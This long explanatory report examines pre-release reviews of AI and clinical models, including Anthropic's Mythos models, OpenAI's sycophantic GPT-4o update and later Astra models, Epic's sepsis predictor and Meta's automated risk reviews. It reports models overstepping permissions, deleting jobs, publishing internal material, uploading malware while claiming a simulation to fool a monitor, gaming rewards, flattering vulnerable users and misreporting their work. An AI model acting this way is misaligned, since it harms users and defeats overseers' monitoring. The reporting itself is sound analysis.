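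Anthropic still considers the exercise worthwhile and said it would repeat it for future models. In a retrospective, it decided to rehearse the tests on an earlier snapshot so that the team doesn't spend part of the 24 hours fixing its equipment. It is also building more tests that run inside the tools its staff use.

### What monitored use changed

Because of these incidents, Anthropic trained the model further before giving outsiders access. It added tasks that tempted the model to give itself extra permissions, delete things it shouldn't, or do more than the user had asked, and penalised it when it did. In some of these tasks, the model had already misbehaved according to the record, and it had to admit this and avoid making matters worse. Anthropic did not reward the model for finishing these tasks, since that could have encouraged it to misbehave more discreetly.

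Anthropic also avoided copying the settings in which the incidents had happened, so any improvement in those settings would suggest that the model had learned something general. This is a better precaution against fitting the test than most of the ones Anthropic described for Opus 4. Anthropic judged the final model greatly improved. The model still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake, but Anthropic had not seen it repeat the severe misbehaviour.

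Six weeks of internal use served as an early test for Anthropic's partners, but the discoveries came late for Anthropic itself, after the model had already shut down other users' evaluation jobs and published internal material.

In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue that testing before deployment remains necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. They want developers to widen access in stages, monitor the model as it works, prepare for incidents, and renew its authorisation repeatedly. The case of Mythos Preview supports their argument, at least for behaviour that appears only in long sessions of real work. But monitoring usually detects an action only after the model attempts it, and some actions are hard to reverse. Once the model had published internal material on GitHub, a monitor could only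 help limit how long the material stayed there.

Monitors can also be misled. Anthropic tested new monitors on the record of an incident from the July search, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public collection used by Python programmers. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. A monitor that read this reasoning afterwards accepted the claim and missed the attack, but another kind, designed to block actions as they happen, reliably caught this sort of behaviour.

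### The separate decision about outside access

The 24-hour review was meant to check whether Mythos Preview might act against Anthropic on its own initiative. Anthropic's separate decision not to offer the model to the general public was mainly about what people might do with it. In Anthropic's tests, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, which would be useful both to people who repair software and to people who attack it.

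Anthropic therefore gave access to a few organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic made this choice voluntarily, since its scaling policy did not require it. It also warned the partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

This was a large commercial sacrifice, but it did not change the model's abilities, so the protection depended on keeping unauthorised people out. According to thezvi's summary of the August risk report, a few contractors still obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to the model. Anthropic checked the logs and judged the risk low. In June it released a more capable successor as Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

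### A training fault that disclosure could not undo

The risk report published with Mythos Preview also disclosed an error in the model's training. During reinforcement learning, a program called the reward code scores each attempt at a task. Anthropic tries to hide the model's written reasoning from this program so that the model doesn't learn to write reasoning that merely looks good.

In about 8% of training episodes, a technical error allowed the reward code to see the model's reasoning. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics tasks. Anthropic did not know how much the error changed the final model, but thought it might have made the model somewhat better at reasoning out of sight or keeping secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a secret task without a monitor noticing. When writing out long reasoning,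 Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. This rate is still low, and the model's greater general ability could also explain some of the increase.

Reporting the error could warn people to trust the model's reasoning less and help Anthropic prevent the same error in later models, but it did not remove the error's effects from the weights. To do that, Anthropic would have had to return to a snapshot from before the affected episodes and repeat the later training.

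The error was difficult to prevent. According to thezvi, by August Anthropic had revised its estimate for Mythos Preview to 5.1% of episodes and believed the error had made the model's reasoning harder to monitor. The report also put the figure at 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came out two months after the first disclosure. Anthropic admitted that it had found more such leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them.

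Anthropic dealt more thoroughly with two other faults, which it noticed early enough to redo the affected training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning in February. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic changed the tasks and resumed training from a snapshot saved before the model had learned these habits.

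The other fault arose during training of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had written examples in which a model misbehaves and then reports it, but a bug made the training teach the misbehaviour as well as the reporting. Fixing the bug mostly solved the problem, but thezvi recounts that Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the faulty examples, in case some effect remained.

Staff could see these two faults in the model's behavior. The leak was probably harder to notice because a model that has learned to write more acceptable reasoning doesn't look broken. A reviewer is more likely to catch it by checking which information reaches the reward code than by only watching the model.

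In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month to overhaul the system. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and put them back only once they had been fixed. As with Facebook's nightly list of bugs, detecting a fault had not always led to its repair. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed tasks had stayed in use longer than they should have.

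### After Mythos Preview

It is unclear whether Anthropic kept its promise to repeat the hold. The April system card has a section on the review before internal use, but the table of contents of the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists no equivalent. Anthropic may have held the model back again without giving the review its own section.

Anthropic and OpenAI did expand their monitoring of unreleased models. After the July incidents, Anthropic extended its after-the-fact checks to most of the internal agent use they did not already cover, and began building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. In 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning runs of its most capable models.

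The August risk report gives an example of what such gaps allow. An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with access to very sensitive resources. The agent could start other agents, which ran without permission checks or monitoring because of some outdated instructions. According to thezvi, Anthropic noticed only because the agent accidentally deleted other people's computing jobs.

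## A warning overruled at launch: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's review of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, produced a warning, unlike Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview. Some of OpenAI's testers had doubts about the update, but users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI released the update and withdrew it within days.

The update had made GPT-4o more sycophantic, meaning it sought people's approval at the expense of giving them good answers. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reports that when a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying exchange, in which a user said they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the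 walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for "speaking your truth".

### What OpenAI combined in the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the company makes such updates. Engineers often test many small changes to the training separately, combine them into one model, and evaluate that model for release. During reinforcement learning, the score for each answer combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

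The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

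An invented example shows how this can happen. Say the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If feedback has weight $w$ and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

$$\text{honest} = 0.8 - 0.3w \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.5 + 0.4w$$

The honest answer scores higher as long as $w$ is below about 0.43. Suppose two changes to the training each add 0.25 to the effective weight of feedback. With either change alone, the honest answer scores higher, 0.725 to 0.6. With both, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.7 to 0.65. Engineers who tested each change separately would see no problem, so the combined model needs its own test for sycophancy.

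### The tests before release

OpenAI did test the combined model, in four ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result | Could it stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality | Generally good | At OpenAI's discretion |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model behaved in conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off | At OpenAI's discretion |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, also answers about suicide and health | High scores | Yes |
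| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs, preferred answers, patterns of use | Users liked it | At OpenAI's discretion |

None of these tests measured sycophancy, although avoiding it was one of OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. The company had also begun testing for deception and hallucination (making things up), but it used those results mainly to track progress rather than to block a release.

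Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, give a fuller account of the decision. Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them down to a few with the best scores for intelligence and safety. One version, known internally as HH, did best in the trial. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language.

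The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both statements could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. In that case, the people best placed to recognise the problem had identified it, but the release process had no way to record it.

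OpenAI and the reporters also differ on the order of events. OpenAI says the user trial came after its other checks, while the reporters say the Model Behavior team's check came after the trial. If the reporters are right, the team was objecting to a version that had already won the trial, which would have made its objection harder to argue.

The update had good test results, but testers had raised what OpenAI called "subjective flags". OpenAI chose to release it and later described that decision as "the wrong call". The person who made the final decision has not been publicly identified, and OpenAI mentions no role for its board's safety committee in its account. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update. By then, how often users returned had become an important measure for the product team.

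### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users complained almost immediately. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI quickly returned hundreds of millions of people to the previous version, known as GG and released in late March, but GG was sycophantic too, though less so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions.

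The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was fully available for only a few days, so it probably accounts for few of these cases.

By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. In one, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, allege that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide in April. He had begun discussing suicide with the chatbot in March, before HH was released to the public, so even if the allegation is true, the overruled warning about HH may have had no bearing on his death.

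### Timing, measurement or authority

The review came early enough to prevent the problem. Staff examined the model before its general release, some noticed that something was wrong, and OpenAI could have kept the version it already had.

The automated tests missed the problem because they didn't measure sycophancy. OpenAI could have known it needed a test for this, because a researcher had described the risk in 2021 and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI was working on its own evaluation but released the update before that evaluation was ready, so timing did matter in that sense.

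A less obvious weakness of the user trial was that it measured success partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also the source of the new training reward. A model trained to get better ratings will naturally do well on that measure. Claude Opus 4's audits had a similar weakness, but in the GPT-4o trial the overlap between training and testing was built into the design.

Rare harm is also hard to see in averages. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 people would include about seven such users, and their conversations would hardly affect the overall figures. They might even improve the figures if the trial measured success by whether people returned each day, since the heaviest users would then count as its best results. In an earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts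 Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be because unhappy people use ChatGPT more.

The process failed to give the testers enough authority. Their review was advisory, and nobody had to answer their objection before the release. The tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, whereas this fault affected people using the product as intended. By the time OpenAI decided to restore GG, however, it knew about the fault and accepted some of it in return for better performance.

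An earlier reviewer who saw the plan for the thumbs reward could have asked, before any training, what kinds of answers people approve of, but would have had only an opinion, much like the testers in April. Such opinions had existed for years. In 2020, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, found that the company's technology sometimes gave disturbing guidance to people asking about suicide or eating disorders. She told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

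Georgetown Law also points to the loss of safety staff. OpenAI dissolved one of its main safety teams in May 2024, and nearly half of its researchers working on the safety of very advanced AI reportedly left in the following months. These losses could have weakened the company's safety work generally, but they explain this release less convincingly, because OpenAI still employed people who noticed the problem.

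### Shorter test periods

On 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that testers had much less time than before. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a reasoning model OpenAI was about to release. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one tester called the change "reckless".

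The sources also criticised the quality of the tests. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune special versions of its models, for example on material about biology, to find out how dangerous a model could become. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the newspaper found that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee objected that OpenAI tested snapshots instead of the final model.

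OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the snapshots were nearly identical to the models it released. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

Longer testing helps catch some dangers. TechBriefly (2025) reports that testers of GPT-4 found certain dangerous abilities only after two months. A one-week test would probably have missed them. Finding out what a model can do may take expertise and many attempts, and a tester with only a few days has to stop early.

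A longer test period would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, at least not by itself. Suppose that 55% of users in the trial preferred HH's answers. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, and with 100,000 it is about 0.16. More comparisons would have made OpenAI more certain that users preferred HH, which was presumably true, but would not have shown whether the answers were good for them. Another month of maths and coding tests would not have shown that either. Model Behavior had already warned OpenAI, and more testing would not have changed the rule that let OpenAI overrule the warning.

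Extra time could have helped if OpenAI had used it to finish the sycophancy test or run the trial long enough for people to tire of the flattery. But someone would have had to order that work, and the favourable results gave nobody a reason to do so.

There is little public information about test periods in 2026, but Axios reported that some outside testers still had only days. Last-minute changes also continued. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, early users complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops and stopped before finishing its tasks. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, OpenAI believed that some of these users had missed late improvements. They were reviewing the product, not its safety, but late changes cause the same difficulty for safety testers.

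### What OpenAI promised

In its post of 2 May, OpenAI committed to several reforms:

- It would treat behaviour problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release. This would apply even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions, and even if user trials looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its other automated tests and user trials.
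- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch and comment on it.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. (It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be minor.)

The most important of these changes was allowing behaviour problems to block a launch, because managers had been free to overrule the testers' warning. Without that change, a sycophancy test would have given managers one more result to weigh against the user trial.

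Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside the company to verify them. More evidence has appeared since then, though much of it still comes from OpenAI.

### Sycophancy after the reforms

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic by using a sycophancy score as one of the rewards, which acts on the cause more directly than a system prompt does. Psychiatrists at Stanford and Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI updated the model again after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, and added tests for emotional reliance on the chatbot.

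Some users disliked the new model and found it cold. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that OpenAI soon made GPT-4o available again to paying customers, and that in October Altman announced a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the same month, Turley told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Anyone who objected to a future update on similar grounds would still have to argue against the commercial pressure that had favoured HH.

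The sycophancy itself had not gone away by 2026. *FIGS* (2026) tested models in conversations of several turns, first with a baseline prompt and then with one that emphasised facts. It also checked whether the models gave people validation when it was appropriate. The table shows how often two OpenAI models failed:

| Model | Sycophancy, baseline prompt | Sycophancy, factual prompt | Validation, baseline prompt | Validation, factual prompt |
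|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8% | 7.2% | 0.9% | 25.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 3.1% | 0.9% | 15.5% |

The most common failure was giving in to pressure from the user. These rates come from a test of difficult behaviour, so they don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use. The newer model was clearly better, but it still failed more than a quarter of the time with the baseline prompt. Changing the prompt greatly reduced sycophancy in both models, but also made them withhold support that people should have received. An emergency change to the system prompt, like the one OpenAI made that Sunday night, may have a similar side effect.

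### Behaviour as a reason to stop a release

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes "new blocking alignment evaluations" that a model must pass before staff can use it widely as a coding agent. It also describes an initial period of restricted use, but OpenAI does not give the length of this period in its account of these controls. These controls go further than the 2025 promise, which concerned public release. However, OpenAI introduced them after its models broke into Hugging Face, so they are probably more a response to that incident than to the GPT-4o update.

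The card has sections on deception, hallucination and mental health, and OpenAI tested whether the model encouraged emotional reliance in users under 18. No heading in the card's safety, health and alignment sections mentions sycophancy. OpenAI may test for it without reporting it there, but outsiders can't tell whether a bad result would stop a release.

OpenAI has since published more about routine updates. The GPT-4o update had no safety card comparable to *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), which covers an October update to two existing models and reports results on mental health, deception and other behaviour.

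The best evidence that a model's behaviour can now stop a launch is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not, because its researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Zeff reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, by then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

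In May 2025 OpenAI had listed deception as a concern that could block a launch, and here it gave up a launch partly for that reason. But outside pressure was also much stronger than in 2025. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation. Releasing a model even more prone to acting without authorisation would have been very awkward then, whatever the company's rules.

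The researchers concerned about GPT-6.1 Astra could also point to its poor results on alignment tests, whereas in April 2025 the numbers were good and only the testers' impressions were bad. OpenAI promised to block releases based on such impressions even when the numbers are good, but there is no public case of it doing so.

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. According to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that reduce these omissions, according to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported less honestly than its predecessor, and seven weeks later it released a model that had worsened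 in a similar way. The fault in GPT-6.2 Astra may well have been milder, and GPT-6.1 Astra had also acted without permission. A behaviour problem can now block a release at OpenAI, but the company decides case by case whether it is serious enough to do so.

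## Review by companies and hospitals that use AI

OpenAI could restore the previous version of GPT-4o within about a day because it had kept that version and ran ChatGPT itself. A deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work) rarely has that much control. For example, a hospital that buys a model to predict infections usually can't change how the supplier trained it.

Before signing a contract, a hospital can refuse a model, choose a competitor's, or demand terms such as advance notice of updates. Once it has the model, it can limit it to certain wards, change the score that triggers a warning, have a nurse check each warning, or switch the model off. Most of these options change the product without changing the model, though some suppliers also let customers adjust a model to their own data.

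Hospitals have a harder time refusing a model that comes with software they already depend on. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a survey of 2,203 hospitals and found that 81% used some form of AI in 2025. Among hospitals with predictive models, 74% had at least one from the company that supplied their electronic health records. Hospitals that used records software from Epic, the market leader, were 39 percentage points more likely than others to use their record supplier's predictive models, after adjusting for size, finances and other characteristics. For these hospitals, declining a model may mean leaving a feature of their software switched off, and a competitor's model would need access to the same patient records.

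### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Patients do better if doctors treat it early, so hospitals have a strong reason to want an early warning. In 2018, Epic released a model that updates each patient's sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before anyone outside Epic had adequately tested it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), published in June 2021, is the best-known independent test. It evaluated Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or 7%. The model's area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than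 one without, was 0.63. Random guessing would give 0.5. Tech Brew (2021) gave Epic's own figure as 76%.

With a warning at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and caught the other 843, so about one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis. Staff were already treating many of those patients. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics in time, so the model flagged about 38 stays for each patient whose treatment a warning might have sped up.

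The disagreement with Epic was partly about what the model should predict. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could raise a patient's score because of the doctor's own suspicion.

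In a later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospitals, the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it only 53% of the time before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). That is barely better than chance at the stage when a warning would help most.

Only Epic could change the model's inputs or its definition of sepsis. But a hospital could have found the weakness before turning on the warnings by running the model in the background and checking whether high scores came before or after treatment. The Michigan researchers needed little more than scores and patient records that the hospital already had.

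### Switching off the alerts

Michigan had paused the alerts more than a year before the study appeared. It did so in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later compared alerts at Michigan and three other hospital systems three weeks before and three weeks after each system's first case. The total number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

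The study did not measure accuracy, and the increase doesn't mean the model had got worse. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The nurses still had good reason to complain, because they had less time and even correct alerts take time to answer. Their complaint led to a change because the hospital had the authority to act on it and didn't need Epic's help. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that elsewhere, doctors learned to ignore the alerts or hospitals turned them off.

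MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, changed how its staff used the warnings while still using the first version of the model. It randomly assigned emergency patients either to standard care or to care in which staff also saw Epic's warning, and it had doctors and pharmacists respond as a team. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic's nursing director says the team's work was effective enough for MetroHealth to end the trial early and show the warnings for all emergency patients. The trial tested the warnings and the teamwork together, so its results don't separate the model's contribution from the team's, and stopping a trial early for good results tends to exaggerate them. Still, the trial is evidence that a deployer can get some benefit from a weak model by changing how staff respond to it.

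### What Epic changed

Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in August 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022) reports that, according to Epic, development began in February 2021, four months before the critical study was published. Customer complaints may have contributed, though Epic said only that it wanted to improve the software.

The new version uses a different type of model and a widely accepted definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. Epic said this definition didn't exist when it developed the first model. But Sepsis-3 appeared in 2016, two years before Epic released that model, so Epic had time to reconsider its choice. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. This lets deployers alter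 the model itself, which they usually can't do.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four hospital systems, each of which had first adjusted it to its own data. It did better than the old version at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Unlike the old version, it remained reasonably accurate when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

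The table gives results for a warning threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each site. The last column shows how many warnings staff would have to evaluate to find one case that begins within 12 hours.

| Hospital system | AUC | Threshold needed | Flagged visits with sepsis | Warnings per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
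| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The thresholds are the best argument for local review because Epic could not have set one correct value for both Emory and Michigan. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed many of the cases that a threshold of 14 catches.

Even a fairly accurate model produces mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. If a proportion $p$ of visits involve sepsis, the share of flagged visits that really do is

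$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases flagged, and specificity is the share of visits without sepsis that are not flagged. At Michigan these were 0.60 and 0.83, and 4.1% of visits involved sepsis, so 13% of flagged visits were sepsis cases (0.025 / (0.025 + 0.163)). A hospital can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more cases.

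The improved model has also been slow to reach patients. In August 2025, three years after its release, 95 healthcare organisations used it and more than 100 still used the original. A supplier's fix helps only the customers that install it, and a hospital that never measured the old model's accuracy may not know that it needs the fix. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review of 22 outside studies of Epic's predictive tools, in which the sepsis model averaged an AUC of 0.65. Epic objected that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. That objection is fair for the current product, but many hospitals still use the older one.

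### Testing a model silently

Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, tested the new version before relying on it. From August to October 2024, the model ran in "silent" mode, calculating scores without showing them to doctors or nurses. A silent test is a good opportunity for a deployer to reject a tool, because staff don't yet depend on it and false alarms don't disturb anyone.

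Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed the 31,951 hospital stays from this period in two ways. The usual method uses one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours beforehand, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. This method gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false warnings for every correct one. The researchers then checked, hour by hour, whether patients with a high recent score developed sepsis in the next eight hours. This gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false warnings for every correct one.

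The hour-by-hour result is closer to a nurse's experience, since a nurse must respond to each warning without knowing whether the patient will develop sepsis tomorrow. A hospital that looked only at the first result could reasonably approve the model and then find the alerts unbearable. However, Tufts tested the standard version without adjusting it to local patients. In the four-site study, where the hospitals had adjusted the model, the AUC for individual scores was 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours. The two studies used different methods, so it is uncertain how much of the gap is due to the adjustment.

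The two studies also differ on a common remedy for too many alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend silencing further alerts about a patient for a period after the first, and found that doing so for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the AUC fell to 0.53. They think this is probably because an early false alarm silences the later, correct one. A hospital can introduce such a rule in an afternoon, but it should test the rule together with the model, much as OpenAI needed to test its combined update to GPT-4o.

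Neither study measured whether the new model saves lives. Review by hospitals seems to be spreading. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals with predictive AI said they checked all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier. These checks vary widely in quality, and a hospital may keep using a model whatever the result.

### Harder systems to check

A sepsis model has one task, and the hospital can check its predictions after learning which patients had sepsis. Many newer tools are harder to judge. Richwine and colleagues found that 73% of hospitals used AI in 2025 to write notes from recordings of appointments. A note can leave out an allergy or add a symptom the patient never mentioned, and nobody finds out unless someone compares it with the conversation.

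*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers test the general model and watch for changes in its performance, while hospitals check whether it is safe in their own routines. Clinicians and developers would agree in advance on the scores a product must reach to pass each stage, and the product would go through silent trials or small pilots before wider use. Most of its authors work for Google, which sells such models, and this division can leave the customer responsible for faults that only the developer can repair. It still makes sense for hospitals to do the local tests, because a developer can't observe how a particular ward will use its product.

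A hospital usually has one of the four sources of leverage, the authority to refuse. It seldom sees the developer's early plans, so it usually can't object to a design choice, such as using antibiotic orders as an input, until the model is finished.

### Meta's risk reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, can change its own software, so its reviewers could in principle ask for much deeper changes than a hospital can. For years, they checked new features and algorithm changes for dangers such as loss of privacy, harm to children and the spread of false information. A product team could not release an update to billions of users until the reviewers approved it.

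For *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Allyn and Bond (2025) obtained internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. Under the plan, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and in most cases gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements the team must meet. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met them. People no longer review projects by default, but they still review some, such as those with new kinds of risk. The product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

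Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that human experts would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audits the automated decisions. Michel Protti, its chief privacy officer for product, told staff the aim was to simplify decision-making. But the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation for sensitive subjects, including AI safety, risks to young people and violent content. The changes may affect European users less, because decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's headquarters in Ireland.

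Current and former employees were worried. A former executive expected more launches with less scrutiny, and so more harm that nobody prevents in advance. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, that Meta does not mainly evaluate them on privacy, and that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises". Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, was more favourable, and thought a company that wants both speed and quality has to use more AI, with people checking it.

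### Earlier review or no reviewer

Automation could bring reviews forward. A team that has to wait weeks for a reviewer may put off asking until the product is nearly finished, but it could fill in an automated questionnaire on the day it has the idea and again whenever the plan changes. Facebook's experience with Infer suggests that engineers respond well to quick comments on current work. Automation could also give the remaining human reviewers more time for difficult cases.

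Nothing in the reported plan requires teams to use the questionnaire early, though. It also differs from Infer in an important respect. Infer added automatic comments to a process in which a colleague still had to approve each change, while Meta's plan removes the outside approval for most projects. For those projects, the clearest effect is that nobody outside the product team has to agree to the launch. (Microsoft, by contrast, has an approval board for AI releases.)

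The plan also relies on the team to recognise that its project is unusual. Boeing's engineers failed to do this when they made MCAS stronger and kept the old hazard rating. A questionnaire can cover known dangers, but a team that hasn't thought of a new danger will answer honestly and still be approved. One Meta employee who worked on the reviews described the job as providing "the human perspective of how things can go wrong".

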